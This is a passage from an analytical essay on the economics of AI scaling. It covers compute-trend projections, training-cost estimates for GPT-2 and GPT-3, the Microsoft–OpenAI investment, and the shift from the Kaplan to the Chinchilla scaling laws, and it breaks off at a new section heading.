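Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when spending would have to stop. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI had first published, which means that compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which offsets a small part of that. In tenfold steps per year, the cost of the largest experiment therefore grows by:

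1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 at the slowest, and 1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 at the fastest

The cost then grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years because he combined the rates incorrectly, an error that adds a few months to his results. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.

| | Private company | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could spend on one experiment | $20 billion | $200 billion |
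| Basis for that limit | Annual research budget of Amazon or Google | 1% of GDP, like the Manhattan Project at its peak |
| Tenfold steps from $10 million | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Years until the trend reaches the limit | 3.5 to 4.2 | 4.5 to 5.5 |

By this arithmetic, companies would have to leave the trend during 2022. The inputs are rough, but a starting cost three times higher or lower would move the date by only about half a year. Even specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would delay it by less than four years.

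Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware. Carey called this prediction bold. He stressed that his own dates were upper limits and that the trend might end sooner for other reasons.

The trend did end sooner. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had held, the largest training run by then would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or roughly a million petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, about twice Carey's figure of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

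OpenAI could train GPT-3 without a huge increase in spending, because DeepMind had already paid for close to the same amount of compute in 2017. The trend mattered only for the models that came after GPT-3.

### Fast progress or expensive progress

OpenAI presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018. Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would run into limits sooner.

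Suppose an observer in 2017 had been impressed by the previous five years of progress and assumed that compute had followed Moore's law, which would have meant a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings. Compute had actually grown 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings, so each doubling had brought less than a sixth of the progress the observer had credited it with. If progress depends mainly on compute, it should slow when growth in spending slows, and AI would by then be less advanced than the observer had expected.

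Garfinkel considered this roughly the default reading, because people in other fields usually worry when research costs rise sharply. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more while making new discoveries at about the same pace. He wanted a clear reason to treat AI differently.

One possible reason is that a machine may need roughly as much compute as a human brain to match a person. If so, faster growth in compute would reach that threshold sooner, even if each doubling along the way achieved little. Carey calculated the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years. The median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, about 1,800 times what GPT-3 would use, but published estimates ranged from 200 to 70 trillion petaflop/s-days. A developer could therefore believe that the threshold had already been passed or that it was decades away. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could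 make a compelling argument of this kind.

Garfinkel's objection applies well to OpenAI's post but less well to the decision to train GPT-3. By January 2020 OpenAI had measured how much loss fell as compute increased, so it no longer had to infer the returns from a list of famous systems. The measured returns were small, as he would have expected, but steady.

### What a trend in spending can justify

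The compute trend was decent evidence that someone could afford a larger training run. It showed that several organisations had paid for very large experiments and had learned to keep thousands of chips in use, at least for some tasks.

The chart offered almost no evidence that a larger language model would be worth the money. Its 15 systems classified images, transcribed speech, translated text and played games, so there was no common score for measuring what the extra compute had achieved. The systems at the top were also a special case, because they learned by playing against themselves and could generate as much training data as they needed.

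Citing the line as a reason to spend is also circular, since the line rose mainly because laboratories were willing to spend. A laboratory that does this is relying on other people's optimism. Evidence about the benefits of spending had to come from elsewhere, mainly the scaling laws and GPT-2's scores at four sizes.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 cost

OpenAI didn't publish the cost of either model. Synced (2019) reported that GPT-2 used 256 Google processor cores at $256 an hour, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed how long training took. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says it took 168 hours, which at that price comes to about $43,000.

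Li's estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 assumed a price of $1.50 an hour for each processor. The next table compares these figures with estimates for three projects from Google and DeepMind. Sevilla and colleagues collected those estimates and call them rough.

| System | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | $43,000 | One week of rented processors |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | One training run at the lowest cloud price |
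| T5 (2019) | $10 million | The whole project at cloud prices |
| AlphaStar, a StarCraft player (2019) | $12 million | Outside estimate |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | $35 million | Outside estimate, at public cloud prices |

GPT-3 cost about a hundred times as much as GPT-2, which came out 15 months earlier. That was a huge increase for OpenAI, but larger companies had already spent comparable sums on single projects.

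The estimates are much less comparable than they look in the table. AlphaGo Zero used about half of GPT-3's compute, yet its estimated cost is nearly eight times higher because the two calculations assume very different prices for compute. At Li's price, AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $2.4 million. That is close to the $3 million that Carey guessed the final run cost Google, which pays much less for its own chips than its customers do.

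A similar calculation gives the cost of training GPT-3 on processors the developer owns. A V100 running at 24.6 trillion operations per second, the speed that Patterson's team reported for GPT-3, performs about 1.55 × 10²¹ operations in two years. Training GPT-3 would take the full two-year life of about 202 V100s, which would cost about $2 million at $10,000 each. This is less than half of Li's figure, which is consistent with the 2024 paper *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, where cloud prices give costs about twice as high on average as owning the hardware. But a developer who wants the model within months needs far more than 202 processors at once.

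Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments. Even if including them tripled the total to about $15 million, GPT-3 would have cost less than 0.1% of Google's 2017 research budget of $16.6 billion. OpenAI was much smaller and depended on outside money, above all from Microsoft.

OpenAI could also have waited for training to get cheaper. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could train a model for about $73 that scored slightly better than GPT-2 on average across 22 tests. The cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Paying the early price made sense only if having the model, or knowing how to build it, years before it became cheap was a large advantage.

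### Jones's overhang argument

Two months after GPT-3, *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) argued that much larger models were already affordable but nobody had tried to build them. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could build transformative AI but hadn't realised it. He thought GPT-3 would end that period by prompting projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

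Jones's case was mostly arithmetic. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. At the same price per unit of compute, a model with 100 times the compute would cost $500 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones considered much further from the market.

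Jones also looked for constraints other than money. He thought linking 500,000 processors might be a serious problem, and designing software for it could take longer than a few months. GPT-3's processors amounted to about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly sales to data centres, so a model 100 times larger would take a quarter's supply. He expected the market to overcome these obstacles if the models were valuable enough.

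The weakest part of the case for larger models was their value. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute would use 364,000. Jones noted the warning but suspected he was misunderstanding it. Anyone who approved such a model in 2020 would have known roughly its cost but would have had no tested forecast of its loss, let alone its abilities.

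A reader asked why Google, which had invented the Transformer, hadn't already trained such models if they were so affordable. Branwen thought Google and DeepMind didn't believe in scaling. The lack of larger models fit that view, but it fit equally well with executives having considered scaling and expected too little in return.

Jones was right that budgets would grow, but they grew later than he expected. Nine months after his prediction, he wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears and that persuading the people with the money was apparently much harder than he had thought. GPT-4, which cost at least $100 million, came almost three years after GPT-3.

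### How later studies revised the trend

Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, far more than OpenAI had, and separated unusually large projects from the rest.

| Analysis | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov | 2018 to 2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, most systems | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
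| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

An analysis of only the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months. OpenAI had therefore measured the period it studied well, and the mistake was to expect the same rate afterwards.

The slower rate is uncertain too. It rests on 16 systems, which Sevilla's team first picked out by eye, and the plausible range for the doubling time is about 8 to 17 months. Among record-setting systems, the trend after 2015 slows to about one doubling a year with AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master included, both from the same laboratory, but shows no clear slowdown without them. Sevilla and colleagues suggested causes for a real slowdown, including a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large clusters and limits on budgets.

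In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that cost, chip supply and communication between processors would almost certainly prevent compute from growing as fast as it had in the previous decade. They expected researchers to turn to better algorithms and more specialised systems. They were right that growth would not continue at OpenAI's rate, and it had already fallen below that rate when they wrote, but slower growth still allowed much larger models.

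Estimates of spending growth have since risen. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Epoch's best guess was that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a range from $55 million to $1.5 billion, and it expected the cost to pass 1% of US GDP around 2040. The 2024 study *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that costs, calculated at cloud prices, had grown by a factor of 2.6 a year.

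At that later rate, starting from Li's figure of $4.6 million for GPT-3, the projected cost of a single run is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.4 billion for 2026. It would reach Carey's private limit of $20 billion in about 2029, seven years later than on OpenAI's original trend.

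## What each organisation committed, and what it knew at the time

OpenAI could not pay for GPT-3 and its successors out of donations. Between March 2019 and May 2020 it changed its legal form, took a billion dollars from Microsoft, gained a computing cluster and trained GPT-3. The largest sums came first, when the evidence was weakest. The GPT-3 run was the cheapest of the four decisions and had the most evidence behind it.

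| Decision | Sum at stake | Evidence in hand | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI becomes a capped-profit company, March 2019 | No fixed sum, but "billions" over the following years | Its game-playing systems, the growth in compute, GPT-2's scores at four sizes | A measured law for how loss falls with size |
| Microsoft invests, July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second | Google's gains from BERT and Microsoft's own trouble copying it, GPT-2 | Results from a next-token model much larger than 1.5 billion parameters |
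| The two companies build a cluster, by about January 2020 | Undisclosed, but roughly $100 million for 10,000 processors at $10,000 each | Language-model runs on about 500 processors | A run of several weeks on thousands of processors |
| OpenAI trains GPT-3, between late 2019 and May 2020 | $4.6 million by Li's estimate | The scaling laws, at least by the time the team fixed the design | Whether the trend would hold for 270 times the compute, and what the model could do |

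The best sources for the reasoning behind these decisions are company emails, but lawyers chose which ones to exhibit. The US government used one in its antitrust case against Google, where evidence that Microsoft feared Google helped the government's argument. Others come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from that lawsuit, calls them a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

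### Why OpenAI took on investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company under the non-profit's control that could take investors' money but limited their returns. According to VentureBeat, the first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable organisation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and they could earn at most 100 times what they put in. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to scale "much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers.

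The emails suggest that OpenAI's reasons for the new structure predated GPT-2, which had come out less than a month before the change. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, though he believed less than $10 billion of hardware could eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person at most things. OpenAI says that it had concluded early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, and that it learned from its Dota project how much more compute it required. By March 2018, three months before GPT-1, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was already commenting on OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm. OpenAI therefore reorganised to pay for very large experiments in general, before it had much reason to think that the most important one would be a language model.

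OpenAI also had a cost problem that its rivals lacked. In July, Fortune (2019) reported that many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and didn't have to pay market rates for server time. Musk, OpenAI's biggest initial donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018.

Many of OpenAI's staff believed the stakes were very high. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that employees voted each year on when they thought AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. This is useful evidence of what staff thought before GPT-3, but an employee could expect AGI that soon without thinking that next-token prediction would lead to it.

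### Microsoft said no first

Microsoft had turned down a bigger role at least once. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers with the latest NVIDIA processors to train its Dota program. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told chief executive Satya Nadella that the deal would cost too much to consider. He saw some value in the publicity and in having to build at that scale, but wrote that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI took the project to Google.

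By early 2018 the mood at Microsoft had worsened. In an email quoted by TechCentral.ie, Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

Scott changed his mind when he looked at Google. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), the main document from the time, contains his email of 12 June 2019 to Nadella and Bill Gates, and Nadella's reply. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the other laboratories' work while they were competing at games. They had since used the infrastructure built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily reproduce.

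Scott's main example was BERT-Large. Google had published the design, but Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had the model for at least six months before Microsoft began, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott could see the results in Microsoft's tests of its competitors, where one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

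Nadella replied the same day, copying in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, and said the email explained "why I want us to do this". His wording shows that he already wanted the deal, although Fortune (2024) describes the exchange as having kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI. Scott had also discussed OpenAI's funding round with Altman over dinner the previous year.

In the readable parts of the email, Scott never mentions GPT-2 or argues that a much larger language model would be much more useful. Redactions cover most of the four pages, though, and may well hide discussion of OpenAI's models. But Scott and Hood gave similar reasons in a separate memo to Microsoft's board, also from June 2019. According to GeekWire, they warned that Google had pulled ahead and that building a rival programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. They also wanted a customer demanding enough to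 show Microsoft what its cloud service, Azure, would have to become.

Microsoft could gain from the investment even if the scaling bet failed, because it would learn to build very large clusters, which it could then rent to others. Hood thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would be worth far more than the capped return on the investment. She also didn't consider the cap much of a limit, because it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies.

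The two companies announced the deal on 22 July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that day that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure and that the two would develop supercomputing technology together. Some of the $1 billion would therefore return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft also got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and, because it had supplied 85% of the investors' capital, an effective veto over major decisions. If that 85% includes the full $1 billion, other investors had put in only about $180 million, far less than the $500 million that Scott says OpenAI had been trying to raise in 2018.

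Not everyone at Microsoft agreed. Nadella later testified that Gates wanted the company to "just do our own", and Gates's view had some merit. Eight months after Scott called Microsoft years behind, the company published Turing-NLG, then the largest language model in the world. Microsoft had relied on NVIDIA's published methods, but the gap was evidently easier to close than Scott had feared.

### The cluster and the run

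According to GeekWire, Microsoft and OpenAI built their first AI supercomputer within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. This was probably the machine with 10,000 graphics processors that Microsoft announced in May 2020. At the speed Patterson's team later reported, training GPT-3 would have occupied the whole machine for 15 days, or 2% of a two-year working life. If the model had disappointed, OpenAI could have used the other 98% for something else. Training GPT-3 was therefore a much smaller commitment than building the machine.

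OpenAI signed the Microsoft deal six months before it published its scaling laws in January 2020. Neither the Microsoft emails nor GeekWire's accounts of the lawsuit give a date for the approval of the GPT-3 run, so the evidence on whether the scaling laws came first is indirect.

Judging by the dates of the two papers, GPT-3's training run could have begun before or after the scaling-law paper appeared. Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. With 1,000 processors, the run would have taken 148 days, so it must have begun by 1 January, about three weeks before the scaling-law paper. With 10,000 processors, it could have begun in April.

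Publication dates matter less than they seem to, though, because all ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper are also among the 31 who wrote the GPT-3 paper, so they knew the scaling results before publication. Brown and colleagues write that they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than usual because of the scaling-law analysis. They gave this explanation after the run, but GPT-3's design supports it, because 1.7 tokens per parameter would be a strange choice for a team that hadn't seen that analysis.

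OpenAI almost certainly had the main scaling results before it fixed GPT-3's size and training length. It is unclear from this evidence whether OpenAI also had them before it decided to build a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Sutskever and Amodei both leaned towards scaling by the summer of 2019, so OpenAI may have already meant to build such a model and used the results to design it.

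### What the participants remember

Nadella's later testimony is the clearest case where hindsight may have shaped the account. In a deposition for the Musk case, he said he and Scott had backed OpenAI because they thought its work on Transformers and large language models, the GPT line, was more promising than other approaches. He may have thought so in 2019, but the surviving text from that year is about Google's lead and Microsoft's poor infrastructure. Those are less flattering reasons for an investment later celebrated as farsighted.

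He took the same tone when he testified in court. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". Risk-taking can't explain the outcome by itself, because some investors take similar risks and lose, and their accounts are rarely heard.

OpenAI's founders tend to stress belief. In a remark quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Sutskever says that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, and that what was missing was data, compute and "conviction" that the combination would work. But Greg Brockman says of the Dota project: "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out." His account fits better with Amodei's memory of 2019 as a 50/50 bet. A team that keeps expecting progress to stop can still go on if each step costs little enough.

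### Why Google didn't do it

Google had invented the Transformer, had its own processors and could easily have afforded GPT-3, so its reasons must lie elsewhere.

One explanation, from Branwen, is that Google's laboratories didn't believe in scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes Google Brain as too practical and short-term to pay for such speculative work. Google Brain did experiment with very large models that use only some of their parameters at a time, but Branwen thinks this was mostly because it hoped to use them in Google Translate. DeepMind had secure funding, so it had no need to risk the company on anything. It would spend heavily on a method once someone had shown that the method could scale, as it did with AlphaStar.

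DeepMind's next move fits this account. In late October 2020, Branwen could find no model besides GPT-3 that was larger than Turing-NLG and used all its parameters on every token. But the model card for DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher dates it to December 2020, a year before the company announced it. DeepMind evidently had the hardware and skill to respond to GPT-3 within seven months, which suggests it had lacked a reason to try earlier. Not everyone at Google doubted scaling, however, since the T5 team had found larger models a good use of extra compute.

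A different explanation is that Google was already making money from smaller models. Scott's email is good evidence for this, because he was a worried competitor writing at the time. BERT was improving Search, and Gmail's suggestions were getting "scarily good". Google answers billions of searches a day, and a model the size of GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large, would have required far more computation for each one. Google therefore had good reason to look for the smallest model that improved its product. OpenAI had no such product, so it could judge a model by its abilities without weighing the cost of each query.

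Google may also have been worried about its reputation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives had refused to give outside researchers access to the chatbot Meena, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. That decision was about releasing a model rather than training one, but a company that doesn't expect to release a chatbot has less reason to pay for a bigger one.

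Google may have stopped at models like T5 because its managers doubted that scaling would work, or because they thought it would probably work but the resulting models would not be worth the cost of serving. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because Google's published work would have looked much the same either way. The commercial explanation is more convincing for Google Brain, which worked closely with Google's products, than for DeepMind, which did not run a search engine.

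### A series of smaller bets

OpenAI's decision may be better described as a series of bets than as one enormous gamble. On this view, each bet was ten to a hundred times the size of the last, and OpenAI learned enough from each to decide on the next. The training runs fit this view quite well. The costs below use Li's price for GPT-3 for all four runs, and the compute for GPT-1 is OpenAI's own figure.

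| Run | Compute, petaflop/s-days | Multiple of the previous run | Cost at Li's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1 | – | $1,200 |
| Largest model in the scaling-law study | 14 | 15 | $18,000 |
| GPT-3 series, 13 billion parameters | 270 | 19 | $340,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 14 | $4.6 million |

Brown and colleagues don't give the order in which they trained their models. If they trained the 13-billion-parameter version first, OpenAI could have checked its loss against the forecast before training the full model, which accounts for 93% of the total in the table. If they trained the full model first or at the same time, the last step was about 270-fold, much larger than the staged view allows.

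Microsoft also financed OpenAI in stages. It had an option to invest a second $1 billion in 2019, agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021, after GPT-3, and put in $10 billion in January 2023, after ChatGPT. In 2022, according to notes by the OpenAI executive Mira Murati, Altman told staff that they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment.

However, Microsoft's first payment, a billion dollars, doesn't fit the pattern. It was about 23,000 times the estimated cost of training GPT-2, and Microsoft committed it before anyone had results from the next larger model. In October 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called it petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. Clusters take months to build, so someone has to pay for the hardware before the experiments that would justify it. OpenAI could work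 up to GPT-3 one model at a time only because Microsoft had already paid for a machine big enough to train it.

Small steps also protect an investor only if the results of each one help predict the results of the next. Earlier results did help predict loss, but they were much less reliable for predicting abilities. A manager who had made three-digit addition the condition for continuing would have cancelled GPT-3 after seeing the 13-billion-parameter model's poor results.

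## How to divide compute between model size and data

A larger compute budget would lower the loss, but a developer still had to decide how to divide it between parameters and text. Since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D), doubling the model at a fixed budget means halving the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in January 2020 that most new compute should go into a larger model. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, which meant that GPT-3 and most of its successors were much too large for their budgets.

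### The 2020 rule

Kaplan and colleagues started from a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps (adjusted for batch size), when text is plentiful:

L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach if training never stopped, and the second is the loss added by stopping early. Compute is 6 × N × S × the batch size, so at a fixed budget, increasing N lowers the first term but raises the second, because a larger model gets fewer steps.

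The loss is lowest where a small change in N alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. That happens when 0.077 times the first term equals 0.76 times the second, so the second term, the early-stopping penalty, should be about a tenth of the first. A developer should therefore stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model could reach.

This proportion stays the same at every budget, so to cut the loss by 10%, a developer has to cut both terms by 10%. The two exponents make that very expensive in parameters and cheap in steps:

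- parameters must grow 3.9-fold, because their exponent is only 0.077
- steps must grow by 15%, because their exponent is 0.76
- the critical batch size grows by about 65%

Multiplying these gives about 7.5 times the compute, most of it used for the larger model. By this calculation, the best N grows roughly as C^0.7. Kaplan and colleagues also looked directly for the best model size at each compute budget and got C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. With ten times the compute, the best model should then be 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data."

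The advice went against the habit of training a model until it almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with training a model to within 2% of its final loss, their recipe would reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute.

### Models built on the rule

Several organisations followed GPT-3 with models that were similar in size or larger but trained on no more text. Hoffmann and colleagues list Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs (178 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), Google's LaMDA (137 billion, 168 billion), DeepMind's own Gopher (280 billion, 300 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG from NVIDIA and Microsoft (530 billion, 270 billion). Each was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG on about half a token.

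These developers seem to have copied GPT-3's token count more than they applied the formula. Under the 2020 rule, the amount of training text should grow somewhat with the compute budget, but most of them stayed at about 300 billion tokens. By the rule's published constants, Gopher's budget would have supported a model of about 485 billion parameters, which is larger than Gopher.

### Three estimates from over 400 models

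Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways.

For the first estimate, they trained each model size for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. They then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels and fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs.

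For the second method, the Chinchilla researchers fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text, so loss falls and then rises as size increases. They fitted a parabola to the results for each budget and took its lowest point as the best model size.

For the third, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

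L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest possible loss. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and the extra loss from training on too few tokens.

| Estimate | Growth of parameters | Growth of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Lowest points of the training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
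| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule makes the model 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much text, while an even split multiplies both by 10. Comparing model sizes at fixed compute on two other datasets, one of web text and one of computer code, gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for parameters, so the even split is not specific to DeepMind's main dataset. The 2020 study reached a different answer mainly because of how it counted parameters and compute and how it set up its small training runs.

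The team also tested the two rules directly at 10²¹ operations, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's compute. The 2020 rule put the best model size at 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve estimate put it at 2.86 billion. They trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Why the best split is nearly even

With the 2022 formula, finding the best split takes a few lines of algebra. At a fixed budget, D = C / (6N). Making the model 1% larger lowers the parameter term by α per cent and costs 1% of the tokens, which raises the token term by β per cent. The loss is lowest when these changes cancel:

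αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Substituting C / (6N) for D and solving gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

The constants A and B affect only G, which sets the ratio of tokens to parameters at a given budget. The exponents α and β alone determine how that ratio changes as the budget grows. If they are equal, both powers are one half, and the ratio is the same at every budget. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so tokens grow slightly faster than parameters.

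### Chinchilla against Gopher

All three estimates implied that Gopher was several times too large for its compute budget and that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and tested it against Gopher and other models.

In the table, MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, and PIQA tests reasoning about everyday objects.

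| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5 examples in the prompt | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | – |
| RACE, high-school reading questions | 82.3% | 71.6% | not comparable |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 72.3% | 61.3% | 71.2% |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
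| PIQA, no examples | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.0% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied on two and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score was also higher than the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023. The gains were largest on tests of knowledge and reading, where more training text ought to help, and small or absent on LAMBADA and PIQA. Both models produced about the same amount of toxic language when unprompted.

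The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size and data, because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, numerical precision, tokenizer and mix of text. The new algorithm and precision clearly improved the results of a 680-million-parameter model, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. Chinchilla also trained on over four times as much text, which made it more likely to have seen test passages. The team therefore put more weight on MMLU and similar tests than on text-prediction scores, which such overlap can inflate more.

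There is also only one such pair of models, and Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation with a quarter of the parameters, though the 2020 rule implied that even Gopher was too small for its budget. The other changes might account for part of Chinchilla's lead, but it's hard to see how they could hide a large advantage from Gopher's size.

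### GPT-3's budget under each rule

The results below compare the two rules at the amount of compute OpenAI used, 3.14 × 10²³ operations (3,640 petaflop/s-days). They are calculated from the published constants, and neither laboratory reported them.

The 2020 rule assumes very small batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the compute, so 3,640 petaflop/s-days counts as 1,820:

- N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × 1,820^0.73 ≈ 312 billion parameters
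- D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × 1,820^0.27 ≈ 152 billion tokens

Because Kaplan and colleagues rounded the constants, these two numbers account for only 91% of the compute budget. Using the rest to train on more text raises the total to 168 billion tokens.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual summary of the 2022 result, D = 20N and so C = 120N²:

- N = √(3.14 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters
- D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1.02 trillion tokens

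The 2022 formula then gives a loss for each split. The first figure in each range below uses the constants Epoch AI re-estimated in 2024, and the second uses DeepMind's original ones.

| Split of GPT-3's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss above the 20-to-1 split, nats | Compute needed for the same loss at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 312 billion | 168 billion | 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 35% to 24% |
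| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 61% to 45% |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 20 | – | 100% |

GPT-3 was more than three times too large for its training compute, but this raised its loss by less than 2%, because loss changes slowly as model size moves away from the best size. Starting training from a different random initialization can change the loss by roughly the same amount.

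The same error looks much bigger when measured in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A model with 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's loss with about half the compute. At the price Li assumed, training it would have cost $2.1 to $2.8 million instead of $4.6 million. The model would also have been less than a third of GPT-3's size, which would have made it cheaper to run.

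A loss difference of a few hundredths of a nat can also matter in practice. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss should be 0.03 to 0.05 nats lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. GPT-3's penalty is about two-thirds of that difference in loss.

GPT-3 had 44% fewer parameters than the 2020 rule called for. OpenAI should therefore have needed about 23% more compute to reach the same loss, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula for models of the wrong size. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware limits usually lead researchers to train models that are smaller than the most efficient size, and to train them for longer. OpenAI may have compromised for a similar reason. The smaller size brought GPT-3 closer to the split between model size and data that DeepMind later found to be best.

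These penalties are rough estimates because GPT-3 used different text and a different tokenizer from DeepMind's models, and the formula is least reliable for models with very few tokens per parameter.

### Rechecking DeepMind's analysis

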